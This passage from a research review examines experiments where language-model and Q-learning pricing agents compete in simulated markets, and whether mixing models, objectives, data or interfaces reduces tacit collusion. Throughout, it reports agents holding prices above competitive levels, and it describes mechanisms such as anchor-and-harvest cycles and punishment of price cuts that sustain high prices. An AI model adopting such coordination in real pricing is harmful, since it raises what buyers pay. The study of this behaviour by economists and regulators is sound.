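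Lee attributes the differences between compositions to where each model starts, how it reacts to early undercutting, and when it stops reacting. The reaction columns below show how often a seller cut its price in the round after a rival first undercut it. Each model's figures combine all the compositions in which it appeared.

| Model | Opening price | Cut after an undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cut after an undercut, rounds 31–200 | Rounds with a price change, 31–200 |
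|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 every time | 51% | 22% | 8% |
| Claude | 2.50 every time | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 on average | 63% | 31% | 27% |
| GPT | 1.87 on average | 23% | 30% | 23% |

Gemini, Claude and usually DeepSeek open above the monopoly price, so prices in their markets fall at first as sellers undercut one another for about 30 rounds. Gemini and Claude then almost stop changing their prices, and market prices stay roughly level. Gemini starts at the highest price and also stops cutting at the highest price, so a market with two Gemini sellers tends to settle at a higher price. In the market with all four models, the single Gemini seller faces three rivals that usually open lower, and half of the runs end near the competitive outcome.

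Opening prices explain less of the difference in final prices than Lee's summary suggests. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, but a DeepSeek-only market settled at 1.51, compared with 1.91 for a Claude-only market. A market with both models also opened higher on average than a Claude-only market but ended much lower. DeepSeek differs from Claude in its early undercutting. It changed its price in 77% of rounds 2 to 30, while Claude did so in only 27%. GPT opened lowest and ended highest, so Lee's account fits only models whose prices fall and then level off.

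Lee did not test the explanation by changing the opening prices. Forcing Gemini sellers to open at 2.50, for example, would show whether the high opening price matters or whether Gemini stops undercutting sooner.

The two fixed opening prices may also depend on the prompt. Claude's 2.50 is the midpoint of the permitted range, and Gemini's 3.00 is halfway between the unit cost and the price ceiling. If the models chose them for that reason, a different ceiling could change which model raises market prices. Tran and Yu found a related sensitivity when they multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which leaves the competitive and monopoly outcomes at the same index. The change moved six of the seven indices they checked, including Qwen3-8B's price index, which fell from 1.86 to 0.98, so the models were apparently reacting to the size of the numbers as well as to the market.

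Inaction is also a weaker basis for high prices than punishment. After round 30, when a seller undercut a Gemini or Claude rival, that rival cut its own price in the next round only about one time in five. A response that rare would hardly deter a seller from making a profitable price cut. These markets therefore meet the loose definition of collusion that Fish and colleagues use, but Lee's data give little reason to think they meet the strict one.

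Tran and Yu tested whether pricing agents punish price cuts by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round, and comparing its rival's next moves with those in the original. Of nine language-model agents that had received no extra training or instruction to punish, they judged that only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Qwen3-32B also responded more strongly than a seller maximising only its current profit, but it did the same when only the current round counted, so its response was not a sign of punishment.

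### Why the seller that lifts the price earns less

In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At these prices, a DeepSeek seller makes about 7% less on each sale than a Gemini seller, but the demand formula gives it 27% more customers. It therefore earns about 0.197 a round, compared with about 0.167 for a Gemini seller. Averaged over the actual runs, DeepSeek scored 0.87 and Gemini 0.59.

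In the price-leadership model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, followers also earn more than the cartel, but Gemini's high prices look less calculated than the cartel's. If one Gemini seller had matched DeepSeek's price of 1.79, its profit would have risen to about 0.187, as long as DeepSeek did not cut its price again. Gemini sellers rarely did this, so the gap persisted.

When Lee paired different models, DeepSeek earned more than each of the other three, Claude earned more than Gemini and GPT, and Gemini earned more than GPT. When Lee resampled the runs 10,000 times, all six gaps kept their direction in 99.95% of the samples. The closest pair was Claude and Gemini, which earned the same in 14 of 20 runs because they had settled on identical prices. Claude earned more in the other six.

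The order was slightly different in the market with all four models, although Lee describes it as the same. Claude scored 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09 and GPT −0.29. The ranking of the two followers may therefore depend on which other models are in the market.

A leader can earn less than a follower and still do better than it would among copies of itself. Gemini sellers scored 0.88 alongside Claude, compared with 0.72 among themselves. They scored 0.59 alongside DeepSeek, so they earned less with that partner than on their own. DeepSeek gained most from mixing, since its sellers scored only 0.24 among themselves.

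A market where every seller uses the same model cannot reveal whether that model is vulnerable to undercutting, because the sellers tend to stop at the same price and nobody undercuts for long. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different scripted rivals. One version, trained against a tit-for-tat rival, learned to keep its price high. Another, trained against a rival that repeatedly undercut it, learned to match price cuts. When each version played a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The researchers then forced a 10% price cut. The first version ignored it, so the cut was profitable. The second matched it in full, and the cut lost money in four of the nine training runs.

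A leader may eventually stop keeping its price high if a rival keeps undercutting it. In an experiment by Bichler and colleagues, a language-model seller kept its price high while a conventional learning algorithm priced just below it and took 71% of the combined profit. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped doing so and both prices fell. Lee's runs ended at 200 rounds. A 300-round pilot gave almost the same results for same-model markets, but Lee did not run longer mixed markets, where undercutting would have given a leader a reason to lower its price.

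### Why GPT sellers keep the market from settling

Without GPT, markets that mixed models settled about as often (50 of 60 runs) as markets where every seller ran the same model (52 of 60). Markets that included GPT settled in only 11 of 100 runs. Markets with Gemini settled in 19 of 20 runs when every seller ran Gemini, but in only one of 20 when two of the sellers ran GPT.

Lee attributes this to a feedback loop in which a GPT seller keeps moving its price slightly towards its rivals' prices. The rivals treat the movement as a signal and adjust their own prices, which gives the GPT seller a new target. GPT was the only model that changed its price after round 30 in every run.

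The loop also helps explain why GPT earned less than every partner. GPT responds to prices from the previous round, so its price is often too high just after a rival cuts its price and too low just after a rival raises it. In markets with DeepSeek, for example, GPT sellers charged 1.63 on average and scored −0.48, while DeepSeek sellers charged 1.47 and scored 0.26.

The settling test overstates how much this behaviour spreads between sellers, because a price change by any one seller counts against the whole market. If two GPT sellers kept changing their prices, the market would fail the test even if the other two sellers never changed theirs. Lee's evidence that the partners keep responding comes from the price paths, and no experiment replaced the GPT sellers with a fixed sequence of similar price changes.

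Markets with two GPT sellers still settled in six of 60 runs. The market with all four models, which had only one GPT seller, settled in five of 20. That market also contained more kinds of model, and Lee did not test a single GPT seller with three copies of another model, so the effect of having only one GPT seller remains unclear.

### How strong the evidence for mixing effects is

Across all compositions, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and same-model markets averaged 0.40, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Much of the difference came from the market with all four models. The six markets with two models averaged 0.36, close to the same-model average.

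This does not show that mixing is harmless or that it has no effect. Large increases and decreases can cancel out in an average, as Lee argues they did here. That argument depends on the individual compositions, for which the evidence is weaker. Lee calculated how often random shuffling of the runs would produce an effect as large as the observed one:

- For Gemini and Claude, the index rose by 0.16 compared with their same-model average (p = 0.035).
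- For Gemini and DeepSeek, it rose by 0.25 (p = 0.049).
- For all four models, it fell by 0.38 (p = 0.017).

The other four compositions had p-values between 0.09 and 0.74. With seven comparisons, a few low p-values can easily occur by chance. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, the p-value for the market with all four models rose to 0.117 and the others to more than 0.2, so no single effect was significant.

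A second test, which ranks the runs instead of comparing their averages, gives a stronger result. Lee reports that the fall in the market with all four models remains significant after correction (p = 0.049). The published figures imply that the rise for Gemini and Claude also remains significant, since multiplying its uncorrected p-value of 0.003 by seven gives 0.021.

Lee also collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days. With all four models together, collusion fell by nearly the same amount in both batches, 0.39 and 0.37. But Gemini and GPT scored 0.30 below their same-model average in the first batch and 0.43 above it in the second, and Lee draws no conclusion about that pair. The evidence is strongest that all four models collude less together than separately, and fairly good that Gemini and Claude collude more together. Lee's broader rule, that Gemini raises collusion and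 Claude lowers it when Gemini is absent, is still a hypothesis.

### Cheap models, minimal reasoning and one prompt

Lee used only the cheapest models, with minimal reasoning and one prompt, and the ranking may not survive a change in any of these.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.19 in Lee and Park's three-seller markets and 0.79 in Lee's four-seller ones, although collusion is usually easier with fewer sellers. Lee and Park differed from Lee in asking the model to reason step by step and in showing it only the latest prices and its total profit, not a table of the last 20 rounds. They also included the early rounds in their average. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and with only six runs, chance may have contributed. The result still counts against Lee's claim that the tendency to collude is a fixed characteristic of a model.

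Model size may matter too. The full GPT-5 scored 0.27 with three sellers and 0.56 with two in Lee and Park's markets, so not every GPT model drifts aimlessly as GPT-5 nano did. Versions from one provider can also differ more than models from different providers. In *EconEvals*, GPT-4o had the highest collusion score of seven models (0.71) and GPT-5 the lowest (0.04). Newer Claude and Gemini models also scored lower than older ones. A label such as "the GPT seller" therefore applies only to the version Lee tested.

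Reasoning could raise prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had language models design simple pricing rules for two-seller markets instead of choosing a price in every round. Reasoning models often picked tit-for-tat, and their prices were substantially higher than those of human participants. Models without reasoning picked undercutting rules more often and ended up with low prices. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers reached high prices with little or no reasoning, so reasoning isn't necessary for them, but it might have changed how DeepSeek and GPT behaved.

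Lee also does not report checking whether each model could price sensibly without rivals. Fish and colleagues required this check before they studied competition, and GPT-4 earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of the rounds after the first 100. Garra ruled out DeepSeek-V3 because it failed the same kind of test. GPT-5 nano might fail as well, since it keeps its price near 3.00 while most buyers leave. If so, the markets with GPT show what happens when one firm's software prices badly, which is realistic but different from competition between capable agents.

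### Cross-provider pairs that choose quantities

A second study, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), also found that mixing models from different providers does not reliably prevent collusion. The researchers used the market of Lin and colleagues, in which two firms choose how much to make of two products and each firm has a cost advantage in one of them. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three cross-provider pairs.

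The study focused mainly on preventing collusion, so it compared three conditions with 90 runs each, or 15 per pair. In the first, the firms faced no rules. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, an automated system issued warnings, fines and suspensions.

They sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The tiers measure how far each firm specialises in one product and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive outcome. A run reaches tier 4, for example, if specialisation is more than 150% above its competitive level. The average tiers without any rules were:

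| Pair | Average collusion tier | Average of the two same-model pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.07 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude from these figures that differences between providers do not reliably disrupt collusion, but they report no statistical test of mixed against same-model pairs. Cross-provider pairs averaged 3.22 and same-model pairs 2.98. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.2 tiers lower to 0.7 tiers higher for the mixed pairs. A large fall in the average tier is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with no change or a moderate rise. The pair of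 GPT-5 Mini and Gemini averaged 0.73 tiers above its same-model average, but with only 15 runs per pair and three pairs to compare, this could be chance.

Mixing made little difference in the other two conditions as well. With the written ban, the mixed pairs averaged 3.13 and the same-model pairs 2.91. With automated enforcement, the averages were 1.80 and 1.84.

The tiers may hide some disruption, however. The specialisation score comes from whichever firm specialises more, so one firm can put a run into tier 4 even if its rival still makes both products. Suppose one model always specialises and another never does, regardless of its rival. The mixed pair would get the same specialisation score as two copies of the first model, although only one firm had withdrawn from a product. The measure is therefore biased towards finding that mixed pairs are at least as collusive as the average of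 their same-model pairs.

The market also makes coordination easier than Lee's does. Each firm's own costs show it which product to favour, so two different models can arrive at the same division without predicting each other's behaviour. Lee's sellers had identical costs and therefore no such guide, so the result depended more on each model's opening price and later reactions.

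## Pairs that differ in objective, information, size or type of algorithm

The cross-provider experiments changed the model behind each seller and kept the rest of the software the same. Even with the same model, one firm may want profit now while its rival plans years ahead, or one may buy data on competitors' prices that the other lacks. The two may also give the model different records and ask it for different kinds of answer. In other pairs, one firm may use a smaller version of its rival's model or an older learning algorithm. Any of these differences makes a market "mixed", but each affects a different cause of high prices.

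Keppo and colleagues tested four of these differences in the standard two-seller market. Their sellers ran an open reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with about 32 billion parameters (32B). The prompt resembled that of Fish and colleagues but also stated the seller's discount factor, which was 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

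A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. Keppo and colleagues call this sustained collusion, but the prices need not be high. Two short-sighted sellers met the condition at the competitive price. The price index in the last column is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Pair | Rounds until the run ended | Price | Rise over the competitive price | Price index |
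|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Two short-sighted sellers | 159 | 1.47 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Full data and own data only | 151 | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| 32B model and 14B model | 458 | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | Never agreed | 1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
| Language model and Q-learner still learning | Never agreed | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |

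For the two pairs that never agreed, the table gives the lower of the two prices in round 1,000, so it understates what buyers paid on average.

### Unequal patience

In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient seller settled at a price of about 1.65 and the short-sighted one at 1.60. By the demand formula, they earned about 0.26 and 0.30 a round, compared with 0.22 each under competition. Like the slow firm in the theory of unequal pricing speeds, the patient seller therefore did better by keeping its price high alone than by going down to the competitive price of 1.47.

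In Keppo and colleagues' results, short-sightedness lowered prices, and there is little sign that a mismatch in time horizons lowered them further. One short-sighted seller removed about half of the price rise and two removed all of it, so the mixed pair's price of 1.62 was almost exactly the average for the two matched pairs, 1.64. Keppo and colleagues conclude that diversity in time horizons itself disrupts coordination, but short-sightedness alone could explain these prices.

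### Unequal data

In this condition, one seller saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own results. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller with less data chose a price of 1.60 in the second round and kept it. The better-informed seller tried 1.65 in round 7, but its rival didn't respond, and it later moved down to 1.55. At that price it earned about 0.28 a round, compared with 0.25 for its rival.

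Their model predicts this, but a short-run calculation gives nearly the same answer. Against a rival whose price is fixed at 1.60, the most profitable price is about 1.53, regardless of what one expects the rival to notice.

The experiment also lacks a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices. If two such sellers had also settled at 1.58, the whole fall would be due to the missing data rather than the inequality. Bichler and colleagues hid rival prices from both sellers in the same market, but with a different model, in their study of how language-model agents reshape price competition. The price index fell from 0.97 to 0.56 on average, with individual runs between about 0.25 and 0.93. Two sellers who cannot see each other's prices can therefore still charge well above the competitive price, but the change of model prevents a direct comparison with the unequal pair.

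### A large and a small model

Pairing the 32B model with a 14B one barely changed the price, although the sellers took more than twice as long to agree. Keppo and colleagues explain this as leadership by the larger model. In the run they describe, the larger model set an average price of 1.82 over the first 344 rounds and changed its price 48 times, while the smaller one averaged 1.89 and changed its price 83 times. In its written reasoning for those rounds, the larger model mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times. The smaller model gradually settled between 1.80 and 1.85, and the larger one then moved to 1.75.

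The supposed leader ended up charging the lower price. At prices of 1.75 and 1.80, it would earn about 0.34 a round and the smaller model 0.30. In Lee's markets, the model that raised the market price instead earned less than its partner. "Leader" there means the seller that keeps the price high, whereas Keppo and colleagues use the word for the seller whose early stability gave the other something to follow.

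Size was also a mild difference. Both models came from the same developer, which had trained them on the output of the same larger model, and they had the same prompt, objective and data. Without a pair of 14B models for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether mixing sizes raised the price, lowered it or had no effect, but the smaller model did not prevent collusion.

### A language model against a Q-learner

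Keppo and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents together until their preferred prices stopped changing. They then matched one of these agents with a patient language model. The Q-learner's table stayed fixed in one condition and kept updating in the other. Neither kind of pair agreed on a price within 1,000 rounds.

The language model repeatedly tried to steady the market. In one run it held its price at 1.59 and wrote that it wanted to foster cooperation, while the Q-learner jumped between prices. When the Q-learner stayed at 1.51 for a while, the language model lowered its price to match. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two types of agent are incompatible, because a Q-learner cannot interpret the other agent's attempts to cooperate.

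A simpler explanation is that a frozen Q-learner does badly with almost any partner it did not train with. In the largest of the rematching tests, the price index fell to 0.13 even between Q-learners with the same code and settings, not far above the 0.07 here. To attribute the low index to the difference in algorithm, one would need to show that a Q-learner does worse with a language model than with another Q-learner it did not train with. Keppo and colleagues did not run that comparison.

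The Q-learners may also have been poorly trained. The published exploration setting is 0.004, a thousand times the usual 0.000004. At that rate an agent makes only about 250 random choices during training, far too few to try every price in every situation. Keppo and colleagues do not report what two of these Q-learners charged against each other, so it is unclear whether there was any collusion for the language model to disrupt.

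The pairs with a Q-learner that continued to learn are weak evidence of competition. Their prices ended 8% above the competitive price, slightly higher than those of the unequal-data pairs, which Keppo and colleagues class as moderately collusive. They put the Q-learning pairs in the least collusive class because the prices never agreed, but a Q-learner that is still experimenting will often fail a test of agreement, however high its average price.

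Deshpande and Jacobson offer a clearer case of one kind of algorithm breaking up another's collusion. In their markets, language-model firms choose quantities. Forcing a few dominant firms to play the most profitable response to their rivals disrupted the collusion and helped restore competitive prices. This rule doesn't give up current profit to keep later prices high, so it works much like a short-sighted seller.

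### More copies of the same seller

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient copies of the 32B model. They report price rises of 36%, 11% and 3%, and conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. But they measured every rise from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In this market the competitive price falls as sellers enter, and the monopoly price rises. Solving the demand formula for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

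| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over the market's own competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Adding a third seller made collusion stronger, since all three charged exactly the monopoly price. A fourth seller weakened it, and the four took 542 rounds to agree. Five sellers never agreed, but even the lowest price among them ended about 15% above the competitive price, well above the 3% in the published summary.

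### The check with GPT-5-mini

To see whether their results held for a commercial model, Keppo and colleagues repeated the patience and data experiments using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. They report the same pattern, with both mixed pairs charging less than two patient sellers. The last column shows the profit-based collusion index, estimated by assuming that both sellers charged the average price.

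| Pair of GPT-5-mini sellers | Average price | Rise over 1.47 | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 2.31 | 57% | 0.14 |
| Full data and own data only | 2.09 | 42% | 0.83 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 2.00 | 36% | 0.97 |
| Two short-sighted sellers | 1.05 | −29% | −1.75 |

The check reverses the original finding on profit. The two patient sellers charged so far above the monopoly price that they lost most of the benefit. Making one of them short-sighted brought the price down to near the monopoly level, which helped buyers but also raised the sellers' profits, bringing them closer to the outcome a cartel would want.

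The short-sighted pair also behaved oddly, pricing almost at cost when a seller maximising only the current round's profit should charge about 1.47 here. The instruction evidently made GPT-5-mini price aggressively without making it good at maximising that profit, so this pair is a poor benchmark for competition.

### One model behind different interfaces

Firms that buy the same model still have to choose its inputs and outputs. Bichler and colleagues tested these choices with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, mostly in a market with stronger price competition than the one above. The products are identical, so the cheapest seller serves all 1,000 units of demand, and tied sellers split it. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, buyers will pay up to 0.36, and sellers choose from a grid of 21 prices. Two sellers at 0.36 earn 130 each. If one cuts its price by one step, to 0.347, it earns 247 and the other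 earns nothing. The competitive price range for two sellers is 0.10 to 0.126.

One interface follows the setup of Fish and colleagues, in which the model sees the raw market history and sets a new price every round. The other gives the model a summary of how each price has performed for its own firm, with average sales, average profit and the recent trend. The model then returns a probability for every price on the grid, and the program draws prices from that distribution for the next 25 or 50 rounds.

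Against copies of themselves, the raw-history sellers charged 0.322 on average and kept 85% of the gains from trade. The summary sellers charged 0.113 and left buyers with 95%. The raw-history runs lasted only 300 rounds and the others 2,000, so the high prices might not have lasted in a longer test.

To find out which part of the interface mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the standard two-seller market and changed one or more parts for both sellers, with five runs each:

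| Change to both sellers | Price index |
|---|---|
| None (raw history, rival's price visible, one price per round) | 0.97 |
| Model chooses from 21 fixed prices | 1.09 |
| Model gives a probability for each price | 1.07 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| History summarised | 0.53 |
| History summarised and rival's price hidden | 0.31 |
| Same, with probabilities | 0.24 |
| Same, with a new decision only every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

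The information the model received lowered prices, but asking for probabilities alone did not. Shortening the raw history to five rounds didn't lower them either when the sellers also chose from fixed prices (1.13), so the form of the record mattered more than its length.

The models' notes changed in the same way. With a raw history and visible prices, 96–99% of notes discussed the rival, for example how it might react or how to avoid a price war. With a summary and hidden prices, only 3–6% did, and most notes were about which of the firm's own prices had sold well. A model that works this way abandons a price when it stops selling, and two such sellers push each other's prices down without considering a truce. Bichler and colleagues warn that notes are an imperfect guide to how a model decides, but here they are consistent with the prices the models set.

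### How a mixed pair can keep prices high

In the harsher market, however, one summary seller was not enough to bring prices down. Bichler and colleagues matched a raw-history seller with a summary seller that made a new decision every round, and ran the pair once for 300 rounds with visible prices and once with the rival's price hidden from the summary seller.

With visible prices, both sellers moved to the top of the range after about 45 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history seller always charged 0.36. The summary seller matched it two thirds of the time and charged one step less in the other third, making every sale in those rounds. The summary seller took 66% of the profit, and the two sellers together earned 98% of what a monopolist would.

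As long as the undercutting stayed small and occasional, the raw-history seller earned far more by keeping its price high than it would have in a price war. It averaged about 87 a round, whereas two sellers at the top of the competitive range would earn only 13 each.

When the summary seller could not see its rival's price, it raised its own price based on its own sales. It continued to sell at high prices because the raw-history seller usually charged even more. The raw-history seller would lose its customers for a while, undercut its rival to win them back, and then return to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this cycle "anchor-and-harvest". The average price was 0.26, still more than twice the cost, and the summary seller took 71% of the profit.

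In this experiment the seller with less information earned more, the reverse of Keppo and colleagues' result with unequal data. In both experiments, the seller that held its price earned less than the one that priced just below it. A seller's information does not determine whether it holds its price or undercuts. When Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history seller with one that read a summary but still named a single price, the summary seller took 86% of the profit when prices were visible and 25% when its rival's price was hidden. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and visible prices, the two sellers split the profit equally when the model did not reason, but the raw-history seller took 96% with moderate reasoning.

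Each of these results comes from a single run, and the summary sellers that competed hard against copies of themselves updated every 25 or 50 rounds, not every round. The runs show that a mixed pair can sustain high prices, but not that it usually will. The sellers in the mixed pair with the most runs differed only in whether the model named one price or gave probabilities. Over six runs in the standard market, both stayed above 0.9 on the price index, as expected from the table.

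Adding a third seller to markets that combined raw-history and summary sellers lowered prices to between 0.112 and 0.118 in three runs. By comparison, three raw-history sellers averaged 0.26, and four held 0.36. One likely reason is that a single undercutter can profit from a high-priced rival indefinitely, while two undercutters also have to undercut each other.

### Why "fragile" and "mixing does not reduce collusion" can both be right

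Keppo and colleagues call collusion between AI agents fragile. But Lee concludes that mixing agents does not reduce collusion by itself, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable disruption when they paired models from different providers. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Keppo and colleagues compare a mixed pair with the more collusive of its two matched pairs, while Lee compares it with the average of the matched markets.

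| Mixed market | Measure | Mixed | More collusive matched market | Average of matched markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and short-sighted (Keppo and colleagues) | Price | 1.62 | 1.80 | 1.64 |
| Same, with GPT-5-mini | Price | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.68 |
| Gemini and Claude (Lee) | Collusion index | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Claude and DeepSeek (Lee) | Collusion index | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All four models (Lee) | Collusion index | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
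| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Collusion tier | 3.60 | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Collusion tier | 2.93 | 3.20 | 3.07 |

By Lee's standard, unequal patience had almost no mixing effect in the main experiment and a positive effect with GPT-5-mini. Five of Lee's seven mixed markets would count as evidence of fragility by the standard that Keppo and colleagues use.

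Both baselines are reasonable, but they measure different effects. Suppose one town has two patient sellers charging 1.80 and another has two short-sighted sellers charging 1.47. If a short-sighted seller replaces one of the patient ones, the price in the first town falls to 1.62 and buyers there are better off. If the towns instead swap a seller, both end up at 1.62 and the average price across the towns barely changes. The first comparison includes the effect of adding a less collusive seller, so only the second isolates the effect of mixing.

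The studies also varied different things. A discount factor of zero removes a seller's reason to protect future prices, so theory predicts that prices will fall. Lee's sellers all had the same objective and data. Changing the provider changed their behavior, such as their opening price and how soon they stopped undercutting, and such changes can push prices up or down. Keppo and colleagues came closest to changing the provider in their experiment on model size, where they also found that collusion survived.

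The number of sellers also differed. The mixed markets of Keppo and colleagues and of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues all had two sellers, while Lee's had four. The runs with three sellers suggest that the same mixture can keep prices high in a small market but lower them in a larger one. No study has yet tested unequal patience or unequal data among four sellers, or Lee's models in pairs.

The same markets can rank in opposite orders under different success criteria. Lee's GPT-only market was the least collusive of the 11 on profit, but its prices were 97% above the competitive level, which would make it the most collusive on the measure that Keppo and colleagues use. The tiers that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use can show a division of the market even if prices have risen little.

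Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use diverse algorithms. Their evidence comes mainly from the Q-learning pairs, where unfamiliarity or poor training might explain the result. A requirement to buy from different providers would be easier to enforce, but it would not change each firm's objective, data or interface. Lee's pairing of Gemini with Claude shows that it could also raise prices.

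## Meta-games: when each seller chooses its own algorithm

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the software for every seller, but competing firms have no common designer. If high prices depend on both sellers having the same learning rate, exploration schedule and starting date, a researcher who sets all three has already done part of the coordinating. Den Boer and colleagues raised this objection to the Q-learning simulations. Carissimo and colleagues go further, calling joint tuning "algorithm orchestration" and arguing that it is a form of explicit collusion.

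Language-model sellers can have a common designer too. Tian (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the strategic advice given to both sellers in a two-seller market. The sellers became much better at coordinating tacitly, and the improvement carried over to markets not used in the rewriting. Neither seller had its own designer, who might have preferred different advice.

A few recent studies treat the choice of software as a game to test whether firms that choose separately would still end up with colluding software.

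### How a meta-game works

In a meta-game, each firm's move is the choice of a pricing algorithm. The chosen algorithms then compete for many rounds, and each firm's payoff is the profit that its algorithm earns. Write $\pi_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ for firm 1's profit when the firms choose algorithms $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A pair $(\theta_1^*,\theta_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$\pi_1(\theta_1^*,\theta_2^*) \ge \pi_1(\theta_1,\theta_2^*) \quad \text{for every } \theta_1$$

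and the same is true for firm 2. In other words, neither firm could earn more by switching algorithm alone.

Suppose that firms in the standard two-seller market can choose between two simple programs. Holder always charges the monopoly price of 1.93. Undercutter charges whatever would earn the most against the rival's last price. A firm's profit per round, once prices settle, is:

| | Rival uses Holder | Rival uses Undercutter |
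|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Holder | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Firm uses Undercutter | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Testing Holder against itself would give a collusion index of 1, but either firm could raise its profit from 0.34 to 0.41 by switching to Undercutter. The other firm would then do better to switch too, so the only equilibrium is for both to use Undercutter and charge the competitive price.

Collusion is an equilibrium if Matcher replaces Holder. Matcher starts at 1.93 and then copies its rival's last price. Two Matchers also score 1, but if one firm switches to Undercutter, Matcher follows it down to 1.47 and both firms end up with 0.22, so neither firm gains by switching. Two Undercutters are still an equilibrium too, because both firms would stay at about 0.22 if one switched to Matcher. The outcome of a meta-game therefore depends heavily on which programs the firms can choose from.

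### A million pairs of settings

Carissimo and colleagues let each firm choose a Q-learning agent's learning rate (0.01 to 1), the share of prices it picks at random (0 to 0.5) and its discount factor (0 to 1). With ten values for each setting, each firm had 1,000 possible combinations, which made a million possible pairs. They simulated every pair 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time. They estimate that this took 4,630 days of computing time, which they fit into a week by running many simulations in parallel. A firm's payoff was its average profit over the whole run, so mistakes made while learning lowered its payoff.

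Their market is simpler and harsher than the standard one. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 6, production is free, and the cheaper seller serves every buyer. Total sales are 6 minus the lower price, and sellers with equal prices split them. Two sellers earn 4.5 each at the monopoly price of 3 and 2.5 each at a price of 1, where neither gains by undercutting.

The meta-game had a single equilibrium, in which both firms chose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and a 27.8% chance of setting a random price. These agents changed their prices often and earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. Their settings were also the best reply to most other settings a rival could choose.

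The low discount factor helps explain the low prices. Sellers using a grim trigger in this market need a discount factor of at least 0.40 to hold a price of 2, and 0.64 to hold a price of 3. The agents' discount factor of 0.22 is too low for either. The firms valued all 40,000 rounds equally, but they earned more with agents that discounted future profits heavily.

Carissimo and colleagues also looked for pairs in which neither firm could earn more without the other earning less. In all of these pairs, one agent learned faster, explored more often and looked further ahead than the other, but earned less. In some, one agent set prices largely at random and the other learned to exploit it. The exploited agent's owner could have earned more with different settings, so it would have needed some outside reason to accept the arrangement. None of these pairs produced the steady, equal high prices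 that Calvano and colleagues found.

### Whether high prices imply an agreement

Carissimo and colleagues infer from these results that high, steady prices between Q-learning agents are evidence that the agents' designers colluded. Their simulations support a narrower conclusion. The researchers say that decaying exploration, which produced most of the earlier collusion results, is not a best response. But every option in their grid keeps exploration constant, so no firm could have chosen a decaying schedule. Their runs are also much shorter than the 400,000 or more rounds that Calvano and colleagues' agents needed to settle.

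The equilibrium also depends on how they score profit. In an appendix, they ignore the profit earned during learning and score only what the agents have learned by the end. The equilibrium discount factor then rises from 0.22 to 0.99, and the exploration rate rises to 0.44. They do not report the prices at this equilibrium. They think this scoring presupposes coordination, because the agents would have to train together at no cost. But a firm could train two copies of an agent against each other on its own computers without contacting a rival.

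Two firms may use settings that are not best responses to each other without having agreed on them. Both may have kept a vendor's defaults, or may not know which settings would earn the most. Finding the equilibrium took a million simulated pairs and full knowledge of the market. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, many people set their own prices even though sellers who used the algorithm earned more on average.

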